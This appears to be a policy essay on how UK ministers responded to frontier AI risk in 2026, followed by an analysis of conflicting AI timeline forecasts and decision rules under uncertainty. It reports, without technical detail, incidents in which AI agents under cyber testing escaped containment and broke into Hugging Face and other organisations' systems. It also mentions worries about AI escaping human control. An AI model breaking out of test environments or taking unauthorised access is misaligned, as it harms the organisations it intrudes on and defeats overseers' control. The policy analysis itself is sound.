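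Labour went further while in opposition. Its 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's legislative programme, said more vaguely that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". According to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*, people expected a draft bill by the end of 2024 and a consultation after the autumn of 2025, but neither had appeared by March 2026.

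Meanwhile, in his January 2025 statement to the Commons, *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan*, Kyle presented the plan as part of a programme to grow the economy and rebuild public services. A month later, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said "We reject the doomsayers and the pessimists" and renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

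The official reason for the new name, Kyle wrote to the Commons science committee, was that it better reflected the institute's work on risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. He had told the Munich audience that the institute would not deal with freedom of speech or decide what counted as bias. But he also said its scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. The change therefore affected the institute's image more than its research on the danger Burnham would describe 21 months later. It also made the institute easier to fit into a growth plan, since few people see national security as an obstacle to business.

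Outside pressure had little effect on this policy. In October 2025 Transformer's *Britain’s new AI minister actually ‘gets’ AI* still referred to a forthcoming AI bill. In December more than 100 parliamentarians called for binding rules on the most powerful systems, in a campaign organised by the non-profit ControlAI. The technology department replied that AI was already regulated and that its framework could keep pace, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. Asked about the bill in January 2026, Narayan said that the government "does not speculate on legislation", as Hansard records.

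His department's position was that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use", as he told Parliament in February, according to Hansard. A medical regulator, for example, oversees AI in hospitals, and a financial regulator oversees AI in banks. This is a sensible way to regulate a tool bought for a purpose. It is less suited to harm that a model causes while its developer is still testing it, because no hospital or bank is involved yet, and so there is no obvious regulator.

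### A cabinet seat for AI

Shortly before Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, Manthorpe wrote in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was "not a priority" for him. His team thought the government was getting a lot right, and wanted to use AI to reform public services and spread growth beyond London. Manthorpe asked whether this attitude would survive "an AI shock".

On 20 July Burnham made Narayan minister for AI, a joint post in the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to Narayan's official biography, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*. Narayan was the first AI minister to attend cabinet. Burnham broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology at the same time. Four days later he appointed Patrick Vallance, a former science minister, to chair an AI taskforce that reports directly to him. The taskforce also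 took over responsibility for AISI, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026).

The dates make it unlikely that the cabinet seat was a reaction to the summer's incidents. According to OpenAI's technical report on the most serious incident, the company traced it to its own agents only on the day of Narayan's appointment, and other companies' disclosures came later. The seat may partly have resulted from the reorganisation, since breaking up the technology department removed the cabinet minister who had spoken for AI. According to HeadTopics' *PM Andy Burnham Lacks AI Urgency Amid Warnings of Recursive Self-Improvement Risks*, an automated and possibly inaccurate summary of a newspaper column, Burnham later said he had needed persuading to put an AI minister in the cabinet.

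### The summer incidents and the first response

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their cyber skills escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed its own cyber tests and found that its models had reached three organisations' systems. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the supposedly closed tests connected to the internet. By the end of September, Google and Meta had also confirmed containment failures. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Australia's prime minister had also disclosed that an OpenAI agent entered a government health-statistics website without authorisation in June.

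These incidents meet most of Birkland's definition. They were sudden, and they mattered less for the damage they did than for what they suggested about more capable agents. But unlike an earthquake, which everyone in a city notices at once, the Australian intrusion became public about three months after it happened. When only a company or a victim can see an event, the timing of its disclosure helps determine when politicians react.

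Ministers reacted cautiously at first. In early August Narayan told Reuters that he would consider regulation to require testing before deployment if it seemed the right way to keep people safe, but that he did not want to end up "obsessing only with the mechanism", according to ITPro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the government's National Cyber Security Centre, was blunter. He said in *NCSC statement in response to recent incidents resulting from frontier AI evaluations* that it would not be enough to rely on detecting an incident after the fact.

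Parliament applied the most direct pressure. On 4 September 2026, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, sent Narayan a letter titled *AI safety and ARIA governance*. She asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient after the Hugging Face incident, or whether he was considering statutory requirements. Three days later, the government updated Parliament on AI in a written statement, HCWS314, which listed no frontier AI bill. The statement came seven weeks after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents.

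On 9 September MPs questioned the prime minister about the report that Anthropic had withheld a model from AISI. Burnham accepted that AI posed risks to national security but said that it "could be the source of solutions to keeping us safer", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. AISI later wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, Mythos 5.1. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had tested them. In August Narayan had called Britain's early access to frontier models "really, really unique", but a month later ministers had to lobby to get it back.

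### From "doomerism" to a tipping point

The government's language changed in the second half of September. On 22 September Burnham said he would put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The next day the foreign secretary told the United Nations Security Council that AI company founders were warning that they could not be left to prevent disaster alone, and added, "We cannot ignore them. Because they are right" (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

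Narayan was more sceptical about the gravest predictions. At the Labour Party conference a few days later, an interviewer asked him about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Narayan said that people in the laboratories should be taken seriously and that testing was "clearly insufficient" without stronger defences. But he thought the "logical loops" needed to turn present risks into an existential threat were "quite significant and severe" (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*).

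On 1 October he summed up this position by saying that the government had to find a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism", and that there was too much doomerism in Westminster, according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster "Doomerism" About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). This places him between two unpopular extremes but doesn't commit him to a policy, because a minister could call almost any policy a middle ground, from a voluntary code to compulsory testing.

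In his speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said that the public had heard "extraordinary predictions" from companies and their employees and was right to expect the government to take them seriously. He announced that the government would use frontier AI to find weaknesses in its own systems, after pilots had helped to find and address more than a thousand. It would also prepare for incidents involving autonomous agents. He warned that a breach of Britain's cyber defences was "likely, if not inevitable" (LBC, *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*). He also said that AISI was again testing new American models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

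In late November a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, to take some services offline. On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of Commons select committee chairs, that the attack's speed and nature indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. Investigators had not established who was responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

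The DWP attack made AI risk a domestic problem with identifiable victims, which the summer incidents had not done. But it was a poor illustration of Burnham's main argument. On the evidence he gave, people had used AI as a tool against a government department, while AISI's letter was mostly about systems that could escape human control. Better network security would help against an attack like the one on the DWP but would do little to keep humans in charge of AI research. Burnham's use of the attack fits Kingdon's observation that politicians often attach a proposal they already favour to whichever problem has just made the news.

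At the hearing, Burnham announced an AI cabinet committee that he would chair. 10 Downing Street said its purpose is to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". Burnham told the MPs that it was not "all doom" and that he did not wish to be alarmist, according to The Straits Times. He also acknowledged that the world could not wait for the November 2027 G20 summit to act.

Within days Narayan sounded more alarmed than he had in September. When a radio interviewer asked whether he shared an expert's fear of human extinction, he replied, "I'm incredibly worried about it." He may have changed his mind, or he may have been tactful, since a minister who dismissed the question that week would have seemed to contradict the prime minister. LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction* reports that he went on to say Britain could reduce the risks in the long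 term only by building the technology at home.

### How ministers join growth to security

British ministers almost never present growth and security as alternatives. Kyle said in Munich that "security and innovation go hand in hand", because businesses will use AI only if they can trust it. The foreign secretary told the Security Council that the matter was "not a choice between progress and safety". In October the government promised that AI would boost "our prosperity, as well as our security", according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

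Kyle's argument about trust is sound when the customer bears the risk. A bank that fears an AI system will leak its accounts won't buy it, so the developer has a commercial reason to make the system safer. The argument fails when the harm falls on somebody else. Agents that OpenAI was testing for its own purposes broke into Hugging Face, and no customer's caution could have prevented that.

Narayan's argument is about ownership. In December he said that Britain had failed to build companies of its own in the last wave of technology and became "beholden to companies elsewhere". In October he had said he would not accept a future in which Britain depended on "technologies it cannot understand or control", as quoted in Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*. September's loss of access to American models supports his point about dependence. But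 a British developer would face the same competitive pressure as an American one and could make the same mistakes. Britain would gain jurisdiction over the developer, which is more useful if British law sets requirements the developer must meet.

### The missing frontier AI bill

As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have announced a frontier AI bill. HCWS314 listed none. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, written later in September, found no movement towards one under Burnham. In October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but did not commit to a bill on frontier models. The day after Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, ITPro listed the forthcoming domestic measures as the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and a National Cyber Action Plan.

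The cyber bill was already before the House of Lords when Narayan spoke at Imperial. It sets security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and managed IT providers, and requires serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. Narayan said the government would amend it to cover "loss-of-control" risks and the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, which noted that many details were still undecided. If an escaped agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital would probably have to report it. Whether the agent's developer would have to as well depends on how the government drafts the amendments.

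Narayan began his Imperial speech with the first factory inspectors. Parliament appointed four in 1833 because earlier child labour laws had achieved little without enforcement. He concluded that expert institutions matter as much as legislation. But the inspectors got their authority from that year's Factory Act, which allowed them to enter mills and enforce its rules. AISI has expertise but no similar legal right of access, and in September others decided to end its access to new models.

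The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill in September. That month Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI to ban artificial superintelligence. The bill defines this as AI able to seriously damage British security by neutralising or circumventing the human authorities. It also provides for monitoring and restricting the resources needed to build such systems. The Commons had scheduled a second reading for 13 November, but backbenchers' bills rarely become law, and according to Mondaq this one was unlikely to get much further without government support.

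The delay has several plausible causes. LabourList attributed it to "competing priorities", which fits a government that had promised growth above all. TLT (2026), a law firm's monthly survey, described a continuing preference for practical tools and risk-management frameworks over AI-specific regulation. American pressure may matter too. AISI depends on access that companies can refuse and that Washington has shown it can interrupt, so ministers may fear losing the testing they already have if they pass a strict law. That would be a reason for caution about forcing companies to hand over models, but it is a weaker reason not to require reports of serious incidents, which companies could make without giving AISI any access.

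### What moved ministers

The change of prime minister best explains the new machinery, since Burnham reorganised Whitehall on 20 July without any incident forcing him to. It explains the change of tone much less well, because he had arrived with other priorities. He told the Liaison Committee that it was "unbelievable" how quickly the salience of AI had grown since he took office, which suggests that he did not bring the concern with him. Kingdon's theory already allows for a change of government, which it treats as part of the political stream.

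Company leaders are more likely to have changed the tone. In mid-September Dario Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea. The G20 commitment and the foreign secretary's speech followed within a fortnight, and she told the Security Council that the founders' warnings deserved a response. Burnham also consulted two of these leaders before giving evidence in November.

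But the incidents had partly prompted the leaders' appeals. Amodei cited the attack on Hugging Face as a reason to slow down. Years earlier, some of the same executives had compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war, and no British law followed. Their warnings seem to have been taken more seriously in 2026 because a real break-in had now happened. It also helped that the companies were asking for restraint that could cost them money. But the American competition regulator Andrew Ferguson suspected "moat digging", meaning that coordination on safety could protect the companies already at the frontier from new rivals. In Britain, Onwurah raised a related worry about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. He had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI.

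Public opinion probably made action easier without determining when it came. Research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, had already found policy "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" in early 2026, Computer Weekly reported. Ministers did not change course then, so a preference the public already held in March can't by itself explain why they did in September. Coxon's resignation message had 175 million views on the social network X, but one person can account for several views, and most of the viewers may have been outside Britain. Narayan repeatedly appealed to the public in his speech at Imperial, which shows that he wanted to reassure them, but it would take polling from before and after the summer to show whether their opinion had changed.

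Kingdon's theory fits best of the three. The problem and the politics came together in the autumn, but the government had not published a bill on frontier AI. When ministers wanted to legislate quickly, they turned to a cyber bill that was already in Parliament. Sobel's proposal was the most fully drafted one on frontier AI, but its ban on superintelligence was hard to reconcile with a strategy that relied on AI for growth.

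The fit could be misleading, however, because almost any missing law can be blamed on a missing stream in hindsight. If civil servants did finish the draft that people expected at the end of 2024, the government had a proposal and chose not to use it. The obstacle would then have been a lack of political will rather than the lack of a proposal.

Baumgartner and Jones are right about the sudden shift in attention, and AI did move from a technology department towards the centre of government. But the order does not fit their account, because AI changed departments before its image changed. The shift in attention has also not led to legislation. That is consistent with their idea of friction, because a prime minister can create a cabinet committee in a day, while a law has to pass both Houses of Parliament.

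Birkland's theory fits Parliament better than it fits ministers. Within two months of the first disclosures, MPs had written to the government and introduced a bill, the text of which a campaign group already had. Ministers did little of substance until October. They then went furthest on cyber security, as the theory would predict, where they had an experienced agency, a bill under way and specialists who knew what they wanted.

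### Late or alarmist?

Critics who think ministers were late can cite the ministers' own manifesto commitment, which covered "the handful of companies" at the frontier, the same companies whose agents escaped in 2026. Lord Goldsmith, a former environment minister, had said in December 2025 that governments were far behind the companies even as senior people in AI were "blowing the whistle". Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, warned that a wait-and-see policy inevitably becomes "whack-a-mole", with government chasing each harm after it appears.

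Ministers reply that existing law covers much of what AI does, and that they have acted on specific harms such as fake intimate images. They also say that an expert institute protects people better than a law nobody can enforce. The pacing problem is a good argument against writing technical standards into law early, but a weaker one against a duty to report serious incidents. That duty would not have depended on forecasting what models could do, and it would have been useful in July.

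The opposite complaint is that ministers are frightening people and may damage the economy. President Trump has dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax". Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks welcomed the October plans but warned against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness". Inside the government, Narayan complained of too much doomerism in Westminster.

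Darren Jones, a Labour MP, argued in an open letter to the prime minister and the OECD that governments must step in whether or not the companies' warnings are genuine. If the warnings are sincere, the danger needs public oversight, and if they are marketing, the state needs a way to find that out for itself. His argument does not depend on how likely catastrophe is, and it supports inspection and disclosure more clearly than a ban.

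The phrase "tipping point" is somewhat alarmist, because it sounds more certain than AISI's letter did. The criticism applies less to what ministers have done. The government's vulnerability-monitoring service has helped cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, which would be worthwhile even if AI never improved again.

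## Choosing a policy when forecasts disagree

After Burnham accepted that AI needed his attention, he still had to decide what to do. The forecasts available to him in December 2026 placed the decisive developments anywhere from 2027 to the end of the century. A policy that makes sense at one end of that range may be wasteful or useless at the other.

### What each forecast is about

The shortest well-known forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, an American research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. On 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone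 than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026 it asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. It defined this as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and expected it in 2050 if it did.

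The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. The experts put the chance of that at 80%, so their answers imply an overall chance of about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). These figures are rough because they combine medians from separate questions, but the experts appear more doubtful than "experts expect AGI in 2050" suggests.

Wording alone can move a forecast by decades. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The researchers' middle date was 2042 for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for when machines could take over every occupation, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. AI Impacts could not fully explain the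 56-year gap.

| Forecaster | Event | Middle forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can replace all of an AI company's human researchers, if nobody deliberately slows development | 2027 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI beats most professionals at nearly all desk work, if this happens before 2100 | 2047 |
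| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | The same event, on the same condition | 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is compatible with almost every row, because it treats a slowdown, steady growth and dramatic acceleration by 2030 as plausible.

Some of these forecasts could be right at the same time, because an AI company could automate its research years before law firms automate their work. Forecasts can also depend on conditions. The AI Futures Project decided in August to forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. Its dates are therefore useful for judging a policy of doing nothing, but a minister who treats them as unconditional predictions is assuming that no government, including their own, will act.

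Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. The AI Futures Project's standard for automating white-collar work, AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, is stricter than the panel's. Yet the group gave about even odds that AI would meet it before 2028, while the panel's answers imply only a 20% chance that AI will meet its easier standard by 2039. The panel answered six months before METR published its study of Anthropic, and might give earlier dates now.

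More data may not resolve the forecasters' differences, because they also disagree about what the data would mean. Some researchers think that automating AI research would transform the economy, while others looking at the same measurements doubt it. METR (2025) therefore ran a small pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, asking eight forecasting experts and ten superforecasters what would follow from several hypothetical results.

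### How a forecast moved by three years

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project described a simple way to predict when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning AI that a company would keep even if that meant losing all its human software engineers. Let u be the number of times faster engineers work with AI than without it. The method assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

u(t) − 1 = (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

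Here u₀ is the speed-up today and d is the doubling time of its excess over 1. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an automated coder arriving at a speed-up of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months. That gives May 2028, close to the mid-2028 date he had already reached by April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

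Kokotajlo also gave 1.04 as a rough lower bound for today's speed-up. The figure comes from a METR study of programmers, which METR thought was biased downwards because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04, the same formula gives the spring of 2030. So a disagreement about how much AI helped programmers in the summer of 2026 moves the forecast by two years.

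METR's study of Anthropic then reported that the pace of progress had doubled, and METR guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. Eli Lifland and colleagues concluded from these figures that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times, and Lifland moved his own middle date for the superhuman researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

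A result this unlikely under a model is a good reason to doubt the model, but also a reason to check the result. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how its researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). If AI caused 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration, its contribution would be about 1.3, which would have surprised the forecasters much less.

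OpenAI published its own figures two weeks after METR. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a measure similar to the one behind the Anthropic finding. Anthropic may be ahead, or the measure may be too noisy to support either conclusion. Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to tell which.

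Naam objects more broadly, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. He argues that the length of tasks that agents could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. But he used little or no Anthropic data, because the company had not released comparable detail. The two camps therefore rely heavily on evidence from different companies.

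A minister who followed only this group would have been confused by how much its assessments changed during the year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the group had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. In November it calculated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Changing a forecast when evidence arrives is good practice, but no government could rewrite its policy that often.

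### Have the experts been too slow?

In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the institute concludes that the median expert "is substantially underestimating" progress. That version of the test had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five solved, but the institute had found the same bias on three earlier benchmarks.

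In a survey in the spring of 2026, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR estimated a horizon of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked the forecasts he had made as a member of the panel. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, a more optimistic forecast than most. AI scored 94% in September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

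Scoring forecasts before they fall due exaggerates how much forecasters underestimated progress. If someone predicts a score for the end of 2026, we can learn in March that the prediction was too low, but we have to wait until the year is over to learn that it was too high. This bias is probably not large enough to explain a gap between 32% and 94%.

Todd also found that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. So an official has good reason to adjust expert forecasts of AI's abilities towards faster progress, but much weaker reason to adjust forecasts of its economic effects in the same way.

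### Four rules for deciding

Suppose a government can wait, prepare or restrict. Waiting means taking no new measures. Preparing means funding testing and cyber defence, and drafting emergency powers without using them. Restricting means limiting the development of frontier AI now. The numbers below are invented, and show the net benefit of each policy if AI progress turns out to be slow, on trend or fast.

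| Policy | Slow | On trend | Fast | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 4 | −40 | −40 | 40 |
| Prepare | 8 | 7 | −10 | −10 | 10 |
| Restrict now | −2 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 12 |

Under the expected-value rule, the government multiplies the value of each policy's possible results by their probabilities, adds up the products for each policy, and chooses the policy with the highest total. The choice depends on whose probabilities the government uses.

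| Probabilities (slow / on trend / fast) | Wait | Prepare | Restrict now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 / 0.19 / 0.01 | **8.36** | 7.63 | −1.03 |
| 0.50 / 0.40 / 0.10 | 2.6 | **5.8** | 0.2 |
| 0.20 / 0.30 / 0.50 | −16.8 | −1.3 | **0.5** |

A minister's advisers may disagree about the forecast and still recommend the same policy. If the probabilities of slow and on-trend progress stay in the ratio of five to four, as in the middle row, preparing has the highest expected value for any probability of fast progress from zero to about 42%. An adviser who puts that probability at 2% and one who puts it at 40% would both recommend preparing. It is therefore worth working out the probability at which the best policy changes before commissioning a better forecast.

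The best-worst-case rule needs no probabilities. The government compares the worst result of each policy and chooses the least bad. Here it restricts, because the worst result of restricting is −2, while those of the other policies are −10 and −40. The rule gives a one-in-a-million disaster the same weight as an even chance of one. The choice also depends on how much harm an unnecessary restriction does. If the result of restricting in the slow case were −11 instead of −2, the government would prepare.

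Regret is how much worse a policy does than the best available policy would have done in the same circumstances. If progress is slow, waiting earns 10 and restricting earns −2, so a government that restricts has a regret of 12. A government that wants to minimize its maximum regret prepares, because preparing never leads to a regret above 10. This rule suits politicians, who expect people to judge them in hindsight.

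But an odd flaw of the regret rule is that adding an option the government would reject can change its choice among the others. For example, a total ban on frontier AI with results of −30, −20 and 8 has a maximum regret of 40, so the government would never choose it. But the ban has the best result if progress is fast, so including it raises the maximum regret of preparing from 10 to 18, while that of restricting stays at 12. The government then switches from preparing to restricting. Anyone who can add options to a minister's list could exploit this.

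The fourth rule is precaution. In the version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. One way to apply this to the table is to reject every policy that could plausibly end in catastrophe and choose among the rest by another rule. If any outcome below −20 counts as catastrophic, the government rejects waiting but may still prepare, while a threshold of −5 leaves only restriction. Someone must therefore decide what counts as catastrophic, and people who already favour a policy will be tempted to choose a threshold that supports it.

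In practice, the results of a policy are as hard to estimate as the probabilities. Nobody knows whether a restriction would cost 2 or 20, or whether preparation would reduce the harm from fast progress by three-quarters, as the table assumes.

### Keeping a later choice open

The table treats the decision as final, but governments can usually change course. Economists call the benefit of being able to do so option value. In a 1974 article on environmental preservation, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when one choice is irreversible and better information is expected, the reversible choice is worth more than a simple comparison of expected benefits suggests. For example, flooding a valley is irreversible, while a government that preserves it can still build there later.

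In the invented example, suppose a government that has prepared can switch to restriction as soon as it learns that progress is fast, and so ends up with −4 instead of −10. At the probabilities in the bottom row, this raises the expected value of preparing from −1.3 to 1.7, which is higher than the 0.5 from restricting now. If the government thought it could choose only once, it would restrict now.

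Preparation depends on the information arriving in time, though. If the probability of that is q, preparing is worth −1.3 + 3q, which beats immediate restriction only when q exceeds 60%. The probability may be lower than that if companies use their best models internally for months before anyone outside can test them. Earlier access for outside testers would raise q, so it is valuable whatever the tests find.

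Both sides of the AI debate can appeal to option value. Supporters of restriction say that a government can lift a restriction but cannot recall a dangerous model once it has spread. Opponents reply that research companies that leave a country may not return, and that the deaths of patients waiting for a delayed treatment are also irreversible. A government has to compare the options it would lose by restricting AI with those it would lose by not restricting it.

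### Testing a plan against many futures

Robust decision making tests policies against many possible futures instead of starting with the most likely one. Lempert, Popper and Bankes helped develop the method at RAND. Analysts and the people affected first agree on the goals, the available policies and the main unknowns. The analysts then build a model that connects these, run each policy through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, and look for what the failures have in common. They change the policy to address those failures and test it again. They wait until the end to show the decision-maker the remaining weaknesses and ask whether those are likely enough to justify what it would take to remove them.

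For AI, the analysts could vary the speed of progress, how well safeguards work, and whether companies cooperate. They might find that preparation fails mainly when progress is fast and government testers have lost access to new models. The best improvement might then be to secure that access, which they would not have learned by arguing about 2027 or 2050.

The method still requires judgement, because someone has to choose the range of assumptions. If the modellers leave out recursive self-improvement, it won't appear in any of the thousands of runs. But if they include it at an absurd speed, every policy fails and the exercise is useless for choosing between them.

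The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, applies a similar test without a computer. He thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. Even so, he considers a plan bad if it needs time beyond 2027, or if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later. An emergency law that expired at the end of 2027 would fail his test, as would a programme to train AI inspectors by 2032.

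### Pathways and signposts

Adaptive pathways replace one large decision with a sequence of smaller ones. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues set out a well-known version in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013). Planners first identify the conditions under which the current policy would stop meeting its goals. They list the measures that could replace it, estimate how long each would take to implement, and map the possible sequences. They then take the early steps that keep good sequences open and choose signposts, measurements that show which future is arriving. Each signpost has a trigger, the value at which the government must start the next step.

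The best-known British example of planning when forecasts disagree is the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the Environment Agency published in 2012 to protect London from tidal flooding. Its planners thought the sea would probably rise by up to about 90 centimetres over the century, but also considered an extreme case in which peak water levels rose by 2.7 metres. Building for the extreme case straight away could have wasted billions of pounds, but London could have been left exposed if they had built only for the likely one.

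The planners decided to maintain and raise existing defences first, protect land that later works might need, and postpone choosing what should follow the Thames Barrier. The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the defences, and reviews the whole plan every ten years. After the first review, it brought forward the deadline for raising defences upstream of the barrier by 15 years, to 2050, because a forecast had changed. It could make this change without starting the plan again.

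AI is a much harder case because governments take time to act. If a new measure takes L months to put in place and capability doubles every d months, the trigger for starting work must be set below the danger level by a factor of 2^(L/d). For a law that takes two years and a doubling time of eight months, the factor is 8. At 4.7 months, AISI's later estimate for cyber tasks, it is about 34. If existing defences would fail once AI could complete cyber tasks that take an expert 160 hours, the government would have to start legislating when AI could only complete tasks that take an expert less than five hours. Many people would find the danger hard to believe in at that point.

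Governments can set a far more convincing trigger by shortening the delay. If officials drafted the measure and Parliament approved the powers in advance, so that the measure took only six months to put in place, the factor would fall from 34 to 2.4 and the trigger could be 66 hours. But METR could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours in May 2026, so the government would also need better tests.

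A good signpost should be able to support either forecast. The share of real research tasks that agents finish without help is promising because a rapid rise from OpenAI's 46% would support the AI Futures Project's forecast, and several flat quarters would support Naam's. A serious weakness is that companies can currently stop publishing such figures whenever they like.

### The case for resilience

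Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the most influential argument against restriction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean like electricity or the internet, which transformed the world, but over decades. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products with them, and getting people to adopt those products. Adoption is slow because people have to learn new habits, organisations have to change how they work, and hospitals and other safety-critical users demand proof. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they had to redesign their factories around it.

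If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, society will have time to notice problems and correct them. They therefore favour building resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, through measures such as incident reporting, technical expertise in government and stronger defences against misuse. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands, because such policies are hard to enforce as models become cheaper to build, concentrate power, and leave everyone dependent on a few companies not making a mistake. They also argue that probability estimates of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy.

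Since 2025, AI's abilities have grown faster than most forecasters expected, but the economy has changed about as little as they expected. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted rapid improvement were clearly right and that this makes the lack of disruption "even more puzzling".

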